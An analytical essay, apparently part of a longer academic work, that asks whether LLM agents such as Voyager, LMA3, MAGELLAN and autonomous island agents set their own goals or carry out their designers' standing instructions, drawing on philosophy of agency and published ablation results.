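Colas and colleagues published their 2023 kitchen agent, LMA3, in the same month as Voyager and suggested Minecraft as a possible next step.

The LMA3 agent had 25 actions per episode, always in the same kitchen. After each episode, ChatGPT read the record and described up to ten things the agent had achieved, whether or not it had been trying to. Each description became a goal that the agent could practise. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also began to propose new goals by chaining two to four goals that the agent had already reached. ChatGPT judged success in a separate request.

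In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "waste food" and "hide an object". Many of these probably differ only in wording, such as "grab" and "pick up". Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 test goals that the agent never saw. They searched its stored action sequences with exact success checks and found ones that achieved 98 percent of the test goals. ChatGPT was less reliable than the exact checks, and in a sample of 100 episodes that people had checked, it missed 9 percent of the successes and accepted 9 percent of the failures.

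These results support the idea that an agent can build up a large set of goals that nobody specified. They also show how much a few human examples can matter. The request for descriptions contained 11 sample goals, and replacing simple ones with more elaborate ones produced a lasting increase in the variety of goals. The component that proposed new goals added only a little variety, and its complex goals all involved preparing a meal, perhaps because a kitchen with seven ingredients allowed little else.

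LMA3 did not use learning progress to choose its goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to do this with thousands of goals. An agent can't keep testing itself on each one, and if it measures progress only on goals it has practised, it has no estimate for the rest. Earlier methods often relied on experts to sort the goals into groups.

MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. It estimates learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and one from an older version of the model, and the agent picks goals with probability proportional to this estimate. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, one success at growing a plant can raise the estimate for a plant the agent has never tried to grow.

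Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and uses the plants to raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals they gave it, four-fifths were impossible, usually because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1 percent involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach at least 90 percent success in every category. A method with such groups learned faster, since its groups separated the impossible goals from the start. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

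MAGELLAN measures its own progress but chooses from goals that people supplied. Voyager is more like LMA3, which produces new goals without measuring progress. But LMA3 and MAGELLAN both learn in ways that Voyager doesn't. LMA3 builds its set of goals from what it has done, and MAGELLAN adjusts its model's weights. MAGELLAN's predictor performed poorly when Gaven and colleagues froze the model inside it.

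### The argument from where goals come from

The theory gives a definition, but someone could accept that Voyager fits it and still say that the goals really belong to the designers. The reply goes roughly like this:

1. No human wrote the particular task.
2. Nobody could have worked out the task from the standing instruction alone.
3. The general aim did come from outside, but so do human goals, through evolution and upbringing.
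4. An outside origin therefore can't by itself show that a goal isn't the agent's own.

The first premise is plainly true of nearly all Voyager's tasks. The second is also true, since "Discover as many diverse things as possible" doesn't imply "Craft 1 stone shovel". But it proves less than it seems to, because the model also brings habits and stock examples from its training, and a task missing from the prompt can still be one of them.

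In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, that proposed its own tasks in a folder of files. It proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers, all common programming exercises. They conclude that an agent's own goals always remain within limits set by its implementation or prompt, so that at best it appears to choose them. But a person practising programming without a particular plan might also start with a calculator.

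The best evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment outside Minecraft that removed most of the instruction. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a coding assistant, control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The first message was "Begin", and an automatic message asked the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The researchers did not give the agent a task or ask it to propose one. The island reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

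Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each, but their histories diverged. They built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran physics experiments. One spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground. Six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the designers hadn't known.

These agents did have some direction, since one file described them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The choice of model mattered more, as agents using GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things even with the file.

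It seems that a language model can supply goals with very little prompting, and that its training strongly affects which goals it supplies. Anyone who thinks a goal that came from outside can't be the agent's own will object that the company that trained the model has just replaced the person who wrote the prompt. The argument needs its third premise to answer this objection.

Colas and colleagues note that the human tendency to acquire skills came from an evolutionary process that favoured reproduction. People also get many of their goals from their upbringing. In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues give finishing college and learning the piano as examples of goals that people take from others. They argue that an agent learning alone couldn't be expected to arrive at goals that humans care about, which is why theirs relies on a language model. On this view, the agent has goals partly because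 of the training text, much as a person has goals partly because of their childhood.

This is a good answer to the claim that a goal from outside can never be the agent's own, because that claim would mean people have no goals of their own either. But it doesn't show that every goal from outside is the agent's own. A clerk who files papers because the manager said so also has a goal from outside, and it is natural to call it the manager's goal. Voyager's case is somewhat like the clerk's, because its designers chose the aim on purpose and the harness repeats it in every request for a task. Evolution shaped human goals without any purpose, and it doesn't keep restating them to people.

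### Choosing the standard as well as the goal

Generating a goal isn't enough to have it. A music player on shuffle picks the next song, plays it and registers when it has ended, but nobody supposes that it wants to hear the song. Voyager, however, keeps the same task and tries different means until it succeeds or runs out of rounds. If its first program fails because there are no planks, for example, it can write another that cuts down a tree. This persistence is a modest form of the commitment in the psychological definition, so it is reasonable to say that the task is Voyager's goal for as long as Voyager is working on it.

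A stricter condition is that the agent must be able to revise the standard by which it chooses its goals. Voyager does not meet this condition because it cannot decide that it has discovered enough. GPT-4 could propose a series of farming tasks, but the next request would still open with the instruction to discover diverse things. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that forms hypotheses within a domain that humans chose can be curious, but that open-ended curiosity also requires it to decide what is worth investigating, perhaps even by proposing its own measure of success.

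This condition would rule out many agents besides Voyager. MAGELLAN's agent can't reject learning progress as a reason to practise something. Cloos and colleagues note more generally that in earlier agents of this kind, a signal or generator built by engineers still defines what counts as progress.

Defenders can reply that few humans revise their deepest standards either. People change careers and sometimes religions, but hardly anyone decides whether to mind pain or want company. When people do revise a standard, they judge it by others they already hold. If having one's own goals required revising every standard, including the deepest, almost no one would have goals of their own.

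The reply answers that extreme demand, but it is less convincing against intermediate standards. Someone who has collected stamps for years to complete a set can decide that completing sets is a silly aim. Voyager has only two levels of goals, the task and the standing instruction, and it can change only the task.

The island agents had something closer to a middle level. The one that made pictures began each session by checking a list of what it had built and choosing a shape that was missing. Another had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then worked out that the catches were too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had given them these standards, and their notes carried what they had learned from one session to the next. Voyager has no place to store such a rule, and its only instructions for choosing a task are the ones its designers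 wrote.

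## The case that the agent follows a standing instruction

Wang and colleagues print those instructions in full, and they take up about a page. The instructions are the natural place to look for evidence that Voyager is carrying out its designers' wishes.

### The wording of the curriculum prompt

The prompt gives GPT-4 the role of an assistant "that tells me the next immediate task to do in Minecraft". The goal is also written in the first person: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". The speaker also wants to complete a wide variety of tasks and "become the best Minecraft player in the world".

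The speaker in the prompt is the character in the game. The prompt refers to "my inventory", and a health score above 15 means that "I'm healthy". GPT-4 has the role of a mentor who guides the player. On a literal reading, exploring is the player's goal rather than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's job is to advise the player.

The request for code uses the same voice, but there the speaker gives the orders, and GPT-4 has to write a program for any task "specified by me". So a mentor tells the player what to do, and the player tells a programmer to do it. GPT-4 plays both the mentor and the programmer, and the designers invented the player.

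The word "my" in "my ultimate goal" is weak evidence that Voyager sets its own goals. People can write in the first person on a machine's behalf, as when a railway company prints "I accept cards" on a ticket machine that has no payment policy of its own.

The prompt then describes the information that GPT-4 will receive and sets eight rules. In short:

1. Act as a mentor and take the player's progress into account.
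2. Be specific about what to collect, craft or kill.
3. Name a single task, in a short fixed format.
4. Don't make it too hard, since the player may lack the resources or skills.
5. Make it novel and interesting. The player should look for rare resources and make better equipment from better materials.
6. Repeat an earlier task only if a harder one needs more resources.
7. Never propose building or digging a shelter, even at night.
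8. Avoid tasks that the agent can't check from its own status, which excludes all placing, building, planting and trading.

The last two rules exclude much of the game. Many people play Minecraft mainly to build, but Voyager may not propose even planting a seed. Rule 8 is there for a technical reason, since Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 that could only read text and so couldn't look at a wall and judge whether it was finished. Rule 7 is based on a preference of the speaker, who wants to explore and adds, "I don't want to stay in one place." A separate prompt, which GPT-3.5 uses to write questions about the game, gives another reason to avoid building, which is that such tasks "are too hard for me to do".

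Wang and colleagues had Voyager build a house and a Nether Portal, a gateway to another part of the game, with a person's help. The person can either judge the result by eye or break the building job into small steps and assign them one at a time. In the second case, the person replaces the automatic curriculum. The rest of the system works on that person's tasks much as it works on GPT-4's, so the part of Voyager that writes and runs code doesn't seem to depend on who sets the task.

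Some instructions are outside the numbered rules. Notes beside the equipment entry and the list of chests instruct GPT-4 to have the player put on any better armour it is carrying and look inside unknown chests. The prompt for GPT-3.5's questions repeats the aim, though without the word "diverse". Its sample questions include how to obtain diamond ore and why a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one. Because the questions go into the curriculum prompt, these examples may move the agent slightly further along the tech tree.

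### From the prompt to the argument

The argument that Voyager follows an instruction rests mostly on how the program works:

1. The designers chose the aim, and nothing that happens during a run can change it.
2. The aim persists only because the harness repeats it.
3. Voyager goes on exploring because its main loop has no end. The published algorithm opens the loop with "while True", a standard programming instruction to repeat forever.
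4. GPT-4 proposes each task as a way to serve the aim.
5. The tasks are therefore means to the designers' end, although GPT-4 has wide discretion in choosing them.

The first three points are facts about the code. The third matters because persistence is usually good evidence that someone cares about a goal. A person who explores caves for twenty years, for example, could have stopped at any time. Voyager can't choose to stop, because GPT-4's reply always has to name a task.

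The fourth point uses "means" a little loosely. A means normally brings about something further, but mining iron for the first time is more an example of a discovery than a cause of one. It is also a means in the normal sense, because the agent needs iron for a pickaxe that can mine diamonds. Rule 6 reflects this difference. A second batch of iron is not a discovery, so GPT-4 should propose it only for what it makes possible. In both cases, the reason for the task comes from the aim.

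Voyager discards GPT-4's reasoning after each request, which adds some support to this case. Suppose GPT-4 reasons that the agent should mine iron, make an iron pickaxe and then look for diamonds. The harness keeps only the immediate task, mining iron. The next request includes the iron in the inventory, the completed task and the designers' aim, but not the plan to make a pickaxe. GPT-4 may well suggest the pickaxe again, since it is a sensible next step, but it has to work that out again. The designers' aim is the only purpose larger than a single task that the harness carries forward.

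### Autonomy over means and over ends

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from something or someone. It distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. Castelfranchi's later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), reserves full autonomy for an agent that has its own goals.

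Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* divides autonomy into three levels. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified. An agent with planning autonomy receives a goal and chooses its own plan. An agent with goal autonomy may have or find its own goals.

When GPT-4 writes code for the task "Mine 3 iron ore", it has planning autonomy, because it receives the task and works out how to do it. It also had planning autonomy, one level up, when it chose the task, because it received the aim of exploring and worked out that mining iron would serve it. Mining iron belongs with the goals that Castelfranchi says come from reasoning about means, even though GPT-4 could be said to have "found" it. The aim of exploring belongs with goals that are "written from outside" and leave the agent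 no real choice. It isn't quite an order that the agent has adopted, because on Castelfranchi's account an agent that adopts an order could disobey and has some motive for obeying.

An agent can have a great deal of autonomy over how it pursues a goal without having any over the goal itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe "open delegation", in which a person leaves a task partly unspecified and can hand over the searching, planning and choosing, and even checking the result. The more of this work the agent receives, the more autonomous it is. Voyager's designers handed over nearly all of it.

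*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives a less convenient answer. It defines an agent as any object that serves a goal, so even a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that generate its goals. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, while a motivation has no such end state. The paper's example is greed, which may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

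Having three iron ore in the inventory is a goal in this sense. "Discover as many diverse things as possible" looks more like a motivation such as greed, since it keeps producing goals and no state of the world completes it. If so, Voyager generates its tasks from a motivation and counts as autonomous. One of Luck and d'Inverno's own examples supports this reading. They imagine a robot on a car production line with motivations to fit tyres, keep its power up and avoid breaking down. Somebody at the factory must have given the robot its motivation to fit tyres, but they still call it autonomous because it generates goals, such as recharging, in response to its situation.

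A supporter of the standing-instruction view can accept this result but deny that it settles much, because the same definition would make almost any program autonomous if it had a permanent, open-ended instruction and some way of deriving goals from it. Luck and d'Inverno also allow an autonomous agent's motivations to change with its environment, but Voyager's motivations can't change. In their formal model, a change of goal produces a new agent, and an autonomous agent amounts to an ordinary agent that is repeatedly re-created with new goals. Voyager fits that description rather well, but a page of text written by its designers connects each task to the next.

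A third reading draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people commit themselves to partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who decides to visit a friend in Boston next month still has to work out how to get there, and the decision rules out anything that would clash with the visit. Voyager's curriculum prompt similarly sets an aim and rules out shelters and farms, but leaves the next task open. Voyager fills in that detail by mining iron, for example. Unlike the traveller, who made the plan and can reconsider it if the friend falls ill, Voyager is following a plan that it didn't make and can't change.

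### What accounts of artificial agency make of Voyager

Philosophers and computer scientists set very different standards for calling an AI system an agent. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Voyager has this capacity, at least inside the game. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This objection only partly fits Voyager. Its objective is pre-programmed and its ban on shelters is rigid, but its range of tasks is less so.

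Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defends a general thesis very close to the standing-instruction view. Popa accepts that an AI system might set goals for itself, but argues that these would be sub-goals of the ones its designers built in. The higher goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system. Animals are different, because survival and reproduction aren't part of anybody's research programme. On this account, Voyager's goal of mining iron is a sub-goal of its designers' goal of exploration.

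Popa's main concern is responsibility. If a Mars rover learned its own way of driving and fell into a hole, its designers would still have to answer for it, because the fall defeats the purpose they built it for. That is sensible, but a goal can have more than one owner, as when a violinist shares the conductor's goal of a good performance. Popa's argument therefore supports attributing Voyager's goal to its designers, without settling whether the goal is also Voyager's.

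Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single verdict and rates systems on five dimensions. Applied to Voyager, they give roughly the following profile:

| Dimension | What a high score requires | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing certain outcomes in varied situations, and weighing the value of possible outcomes | At least minimal, since it tries new means after a failure |
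| Autonomy | Acting without outside prompting, learning, and developing goals that the designer did not supply | Moderate |
| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without human help | Low, because its world is virtual |
| Planning | Making and following long plans based on learned knowledge | Some, though the harness does not carry plans from task to task |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons and revising them | Doubtful |

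The autonomy score matters most here. Dung contrasts ChatGPT, which acts only when someone sends it a prompt, with game-playing programs that act continuously on their own. Voyager combines the two, because GPT-4 acts only when prompted but the harness sends the prompts. To score higher, a system needs to learn and to develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. Voyager earns some credit because nobody gave it the goal of mining iron, but it loses some because GPT-4 knew so much about Minecraft before the run. Dung's example of high autonomy is a cat, which acquires new preferences during its life. Voyager acquires new tasks, but its preference for novelty stays the same.

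Dung also wants an account of agency to be neutral about origins, so that a designed system can in principle score as highly as an evolved one. Voyager can therefore be an agent even though people wrote its aim.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning, which matches outputs to labelled examples, are not. His reason is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how far an output helps to achieve a goal. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, a language agent meets this condition only if it modifies itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to reach them through several steps. This excludes systems whose success comes wholly from the designer's knowledge.

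GPT-4 is frozen, but Voyager as a whole modifies itself in a modest way, for example when it stores a working program for mining iron, so it arguably counts as an agent by this condition. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't normally choose its own reward either, so a system can meet Butlin's standard while pursuing a goal that somebody else set. On either account, Voyager can be an agent and still follow an instruction.

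### The employee with nothing to do

If a manager tells an employee to "find something useful to do" and the employee decides to sort the stockroom, the intention to sort it is the employee's, even though it serves the manager's wish. The manager never had that intention and may not know that the stockroom is untidy. Voyager is similar, since its designers asked for discoveries and GPT-4 proposed iron as a goal.

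This is a good objection to the claim that Voyager's tasks belong only to its designers. It fits with *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which defines intention for AI agents and uses the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. If behaviour is the right evidence, an agent can intend to mine iron no matter who wrote the broader aim that mining serves.

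The comparison is weaker for the aim itself. The employee has reasons to go along with the manager, such as wages or pride in the shop, and can question the instruction or resign. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe helpers who reach the requested result by a different plan, or who set the request aside to protect an interest that the other person overlooked. An employee might report that the roof is leaking and that the stock should go elsewhere. GPT-4 can do very little of this. Its reasoning might support building a shelter so that the player discovers more in the long run, but rule 7 forbids the task, and the harness doesn't pass GPT-4's objections to anyone.

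### How much an open instruction explains

The instruction is the same for every task, so it can't by itself explain why the agent mined iron on one occasion and caught fish on another. Wang and colleagues describe open-ended exploration as an abstract goal that is hard to carry out without a suitable curriculum. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent partly as something whose goals and actions always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of behaviour and its environment. By that definition, the explanation for mining iron would include the stone pickaxe in the inventory, the ore nearby and the tasks already on the list.

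But the prompt as a whole is much less open than its aim. If an agent with a stone pickaxe is standing near iron ore, the advice to upgrade its tools with better materials almost directly suggests mining the iron. The rules also explain why each task fits in a short phrase, why the agent can usually check it from the inventory, and why none should involve building a house. The choice to catch a fish depends more on the nearby river and on what GPT-4 considers interesting. The instruction therefore explains some tasks much better than others, and an experiment that changes one part of the prompt at a time could measure the difference.

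### The agent's tasks and the designers' standard

An intermediate view is that the tasks are the agent's own, while the standard for choosing them is the designers'. For mining iron, it looks like this:

| Level | Content | Who sets it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Discover diverse things, within the eight rules | The designers | Not during a run |
| Task | Mine 3 iron ore | GPT-4, in reply to the curriculum prompt | When the harness asks for a new task |
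| Steps | Get a stone pickaxe, find the ore, dig it out | GPT-4, in the code | In each prompting iteration |

This view depends on who controls a goal rather than where the goal came from. The designers keep control of the standard, while the agent chooses its tasks and can choose different ones next time.

The view leads to two expectations, even if it is only a compromise. A new standard should change the whole range of tasks, while a new location under the same standard should change particular tasks but leave the general pattern in place.

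The line between task and standard isn't perfectly sharp. If the agent is carrying an iron chestplate and wearing nothing, the note about armour largely determines the next task, so "Equip iron chestplate" comes from the designers much more than "Catch 3 fish" would. Part of the standard also comes from the model, because rule 5 requires tasks to be interesting but doesn't define the word, and GPT-4 has to judge this using whatever taste it acquired in training.

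## What determines the next task

The intermediate view predicts that a new standard would change many more of the agent's tasks than a new location would. Researchers can test such predictions by changing one thing about an agent and watching what it does next.

### Four inputs

Voyager's next task depends on four inputs:

g = f(I, s, h, M)

As before, I is the standing instruction and s is the agent's state. The next task is g, h combines the lists of completed and failed tasks, and M is the model, with the knowledge and tendencies it acquired in training. The function f is how the harness combines the inputs. It also affects the next task, because the warm-up schedule keeps much of s out of the early prompts. The equation ignores the slight randomness in GPT-4's answers.

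Both views of Voyager can accept this equation. They differ in what they predict when somebody changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | If the agent sets its own goals | If it follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| I: a new aim | Some of its old interests survive | The whole range of tasks moves to the new aim |
| s: a new world | Different tasks | Different tasks in the same general pattern |
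| h: a new record | Different tasks | Different tasks in the same general pattern |
| M: another model of similar ability | Noticeably different interests | A similar range, with different details |

Changing the world or the record does little to distinguish the two views, because even a perfectly obedient explorer would collect cactus in a desert and fish by a river. Changing the aim or the model is more informative, but the predictions are still loose. People who set their own goals sometimes take suggestions, and two people given the same vague order will carry it out differently.

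### Voyager and three simpler agents

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 prompting iterations each. It obtained an average of 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of three simpler agents.

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were all adapted from programs for text tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds a step for reflecting on mistakes. AutoGPT breaks a large goal into subgoals and makes a new plan if three subgoals in a row produce no new item. Each received the same task, "explore the world and get as many items as possible".

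| Agent | Items in each trial | Iterations to a wooden tool | Iterations to an iron tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 135 |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 21 |

Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three trials, after 102 iterations. Wang and colleagues credit AutoGPT with iron tools in all three trials, but the item list for its first trial contains no tools.

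The simpler agents had nearly the same aim as Voyager, but two of them made almost no progress. In one trial, ReAct ended up with dirt and a piece of pointed dripstone. An open-ended aim therefore wasn't enough to produce sustained exploration, and the agent also needed something to turn that aim into a series of tasks it could manage.

Reflexion is the most useful comparison because it had the same kinds of feedback as Voyager, including self-verification, and lacked only the curriculum and the skill library. The missing library can't explain why Reflexion never made a wooden tool, since Voyager made one after 7 iterations without its library. The missing curriculum is therefore the most likely explanation, although the agents also had different prompts.

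This result counts against a simple version of the standing-instruction view, in which the aim drives the agent's progress and the specific tasks matter little. It gives the other view little support, because the designers also wrote the rules that made the curriculum effective.

Some newer models have a similar weakness. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had 100 steps to explore three environments with no task, and were scored on the share of important places, objects and states they found. Open-source models explored little, and shallow or repetitive exploration could make later tasks harder because it filled the agent's context with unhelpful observations. A definite goal may be easier to pursue without a curriculum, which is how Faldor and colleagues' agents hunted the dragon.

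### Replacing the curriculum

Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager with parts removed or replaced. In one version, the harness drew each task at random from a list of 101 items, and the number of items discovered fell by 93 percent, to about 4.

Voyager had obtained all 101 items in other runs, so the random curriculum set much the same tasks as GPT-4 had, but in an order that ignored what the agent could do. An agent with an empty inventory might have to get a diamond and then, after four failures, an iron chestplate. Kanitscheider and colleagues' argument about chains of tasks predicts this kind of waste.

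A random draw removes the influence of all the equation's four inputs at once. The 93 percent drop therefore shows that at least some of them matter a great deal, but not which ones. GPT-4 might have been responding mainly to the inventory, the list of completed tasks or what it already knew about the tech tree.

A hand-made curriculum also did worse than the automatic one. It had ten steps:

1. Mine 3 wood logs.
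2. Craft a crafting table.
3. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine 11 cobblestone.
5. Craft a stone pickaxe.
6. Craft a furnace.
7. Mine 3 iron ore.
8. Smelt the iron ore.
9. Craft an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

The list is a sensible route to a diamond. Its 11 cobblestones, for example, are exactly enough for the pickaxe and the furnace. But the experiment measured how many different items the agent found, and an agent that followed the list perfectly would need only about a dozen. The comparison was not very fair to human planners, who could have written a list that included fishing, wool and copper. Wang and colleagues' other objection, that a fixed list takes no account of the agent's situation, is stronger.

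Removing self-verification reduced the number of items by 73 percent, to about 17. Without it, the agent spent four rounds writing and revising code for every task, even if it had succeeded earlier, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The full system could move on after one round. Some of the loss must come from this wasted time. Self-verification also determines which tasks go on the completed list, so removing it probably damaged h as well.

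Wang and colleagues tested Voyager with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for writing code, but kept GPT-4 for choosing tasks and checking results. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code. This doesn't show that a better model chooses better tasks, because GPT-4 chose the tasks in both cases. Worse code could affect the choice of tasks only indirectly, by leaving the agent with fewer items and a longer list of failures.

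The other three ablations removed the skill library, the environment feedback and the execution errors. None of the six changed the curriculum's aim or model, so they provide little evidence about the effects of those two changes, which would best distinguish the views.

### One instruction in three worlds

The item lists from Voyager's three main trials are a rough test of s, because all three used the same model and instruction. The first agent passed through desert, savanna and bamboo jungle. The second spent much of its time in snow, and the third travelled through birch forest, frozen peaks and ocean.

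Together, the lists contain 105 different items, of which 30 appear in all three and 52 in only one. The shared items include stone and iron pickaxes, a furnace, a shield, an iron sword and a full set of iron armour. Only the first agent found cactus, bamboo and sandstone, only the second found snowballs and amethyst, and only the third found kelp and gold.

This is roughly what the intermediate view predicts. The local finds varied with the terrain, while the equipment matched the prompt's advice to make better tools and wear better armour. But an agent's items don't necessarily reflect its tasks, since it may pick up gravel while looking for something else. The common core could also come from the game, which requires nearly every player to make a stone pickaxe, or from what GPT-4 has learned about how people normally play.

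### What the model brings with it

It is usually hard to tell when a proposed task comes from the model's prior knowledge. If GPT-4 proposes an iron sword, the idea might come from training, the game state or the questions and answers in the prompt. Mistakes, such as proposing the nonexistent copper sword, are clearer evidence of prior knowledge. The agent couldn't have seen one in the game, and the standing instruction doesn't mention copper.

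GPT-4 had presumably extended the familiar pattern of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond swords to copper. The other inputs probably helped, since all three agents had copper ingots at some point and the prompt recommends making equipment from better materials. So even a task that seems to come purely from the model's prior may need a suitable inventory and instruction.

*Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, separates what Voyager finds from what GPT-4 already knows. Its example is getting rotten flesh, which zombies drop. The agent has to see a zombie and also recognize that killing it would produce the flesh, so the chance of success is roughly a product:

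S = C × R

C, for curiosity, is the chance that the agent sees a zombie. R, for recognition, is the chance that it knows what zombies drop, given that it has seen one. The chance of success is C times R, so if C is 80 percent, an R of 90 percent gives a 72 percent chance of success, and an R of 10 percent gives 8 percent. GPT-4 has a high R because of its training, whereas people playing an unfamiliar game have to work out such things for themselves. Voyager's item count therefore partly measures how well GPT-4 already knew Minecraft.

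Wang and colleagues replaced the version of GPT-4 used throughout Voyager with one released three months later and found about the same performance. This is weak evidence about how much the choice of model matters, since the two versions were probably very similar.

Smyth and Suglia made a bigger change, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o, and ran the system three times for 30 iterations each. It took an average of 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original paper. Two of the three runs reached an iron pickaxe. Smyth and Suglia also added a rule to the curriculum prompt saying that a crafting table should be one of the first goals, presumably because GPT-4o wasn't proposing one early enough.

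The new model therefore seems to have changed some details but not the general direction, which fits the standing-instruction view. However, two agents could make pickaxes at the same pace and spend the rest of their time quite differently, so the timing of pickaxes is weak evidence about an agent's other tasks.

The choice of model matters more when the instruction is less specific. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times for ten cycles. The models could save notes and send messages to a human operator, but had no game or other world to act in.

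GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, and one o3 agent designed an algorithm based on ant colonies. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three runs. Grok 4 developed a philosophical framework in one run, ran experiments on its own creativity in another and carried out a project in the third. Every model received the same prompt, though it wasn't completely neutral, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration".

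These results suggest that the more the prompt specifies, the less the model's own habits affect the choice of task. Voyager's page of rules leaves fairly little room for those habits, while a nearly empty prompt leaves a great deal. GPT-4's influence on Voyager's tasks therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model.

### Changing the instruction

Smyth and Suglia's final experiment comes closest to a direct test of I. They changed Voyager's goal from discovery to construction, telling the agent to "build as many diverse things as possible", and rewrote the player in the prompt as someone who wanted to be the game's top builder. They removed the bans on building and required the agent to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before it started a structure. They also changed the sample answer from getting a log to making a wooden pole three blocks high.

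The agent started building, and in 12 runs of 50 iterations each, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures. Its building tasks succeeded 39 percent of the time. It still collected materials, but mainly for building. "Mine 4 logs" could be a sensible task for either an explorer or a builder, so one task can reveal very little about an agent's broader aim.

The original Voyager had no screenshots, but Smyth and Suglia also tried GPT-4o with screenshots and almost the original prompt. That agent kept making pickaxes at about the same pace as GPT-4o without screenshots, so the turn to building came with the new prompts, not the screenshots. It isn't clear how much of it came from the new aim, because the old prompt prohibited building and they had also changed the prompts for writing and checking code.

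This is good evidence that the designers control the range of tasks, and the standing-instruction view predicted this result. The model's earlier tendencies didn't persist in any obvious way. But Smyth and Suglia were trying to get the agent to build, so they had no particular reason to look for signs that they did.

A person can also set the tasks instead of the automatic curriculum. Smyth and Suglia turned the curriculum off and entered five building tasks by hand, with ten attempts at each. They inspected the results and judged 18 of the 50 attempts successful: seven poles, six staircases, two walls, two pyramids and one Nether Portal. Flat worlds were easier, accounting for 12 of the 18 successes. The model's self-verification also accepted two incorrect pyramids.

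Wang and colleagues' earlier trial with a human curriculum supports the same conclusion, though it was a demonstration and reported no success rates. Since the code-writing component attempts whatever task it receives, any goals of the agent's own must come from the component that proposes tasks, or from the system as a whole.

### Models that choose tasks for other agents

In *OMNI*, a language model judges tasks for a separate agent trained by reinforcement learning. One experiment used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The experiment mixed 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting with 90 dull variations, such as collecting different amounts of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

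The experiment compared three ways of choosing the next task, with ten runs of 100 million steps for each. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20 percent of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
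| By learning progress and a model's judgment | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The model, an early version of GPT-3, made such a difference because there were so many dull tasks. If one interesting task and 90 dull ones all show the same learning progress, a system that weights tasks only by progress picks the interesting one about 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the weight of every dull task by 0.001, as *OMNI* does, raises that to about 92 percent.

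This comparison isolates the model's judgment better than any of Voyager's ablations, because the last two rows differ only in whether the model helped choose tasks. But the model was meant to reproduce human judgment. Its prompt contained examples of how to choose, along with an "ultimate goal" of learning many interestingly different skills. A version that replaced the model's judgments with the researchers' own labels performed almost identically. GPT-3 strongly influenced the tasks by reproducing the researchers' preferences.

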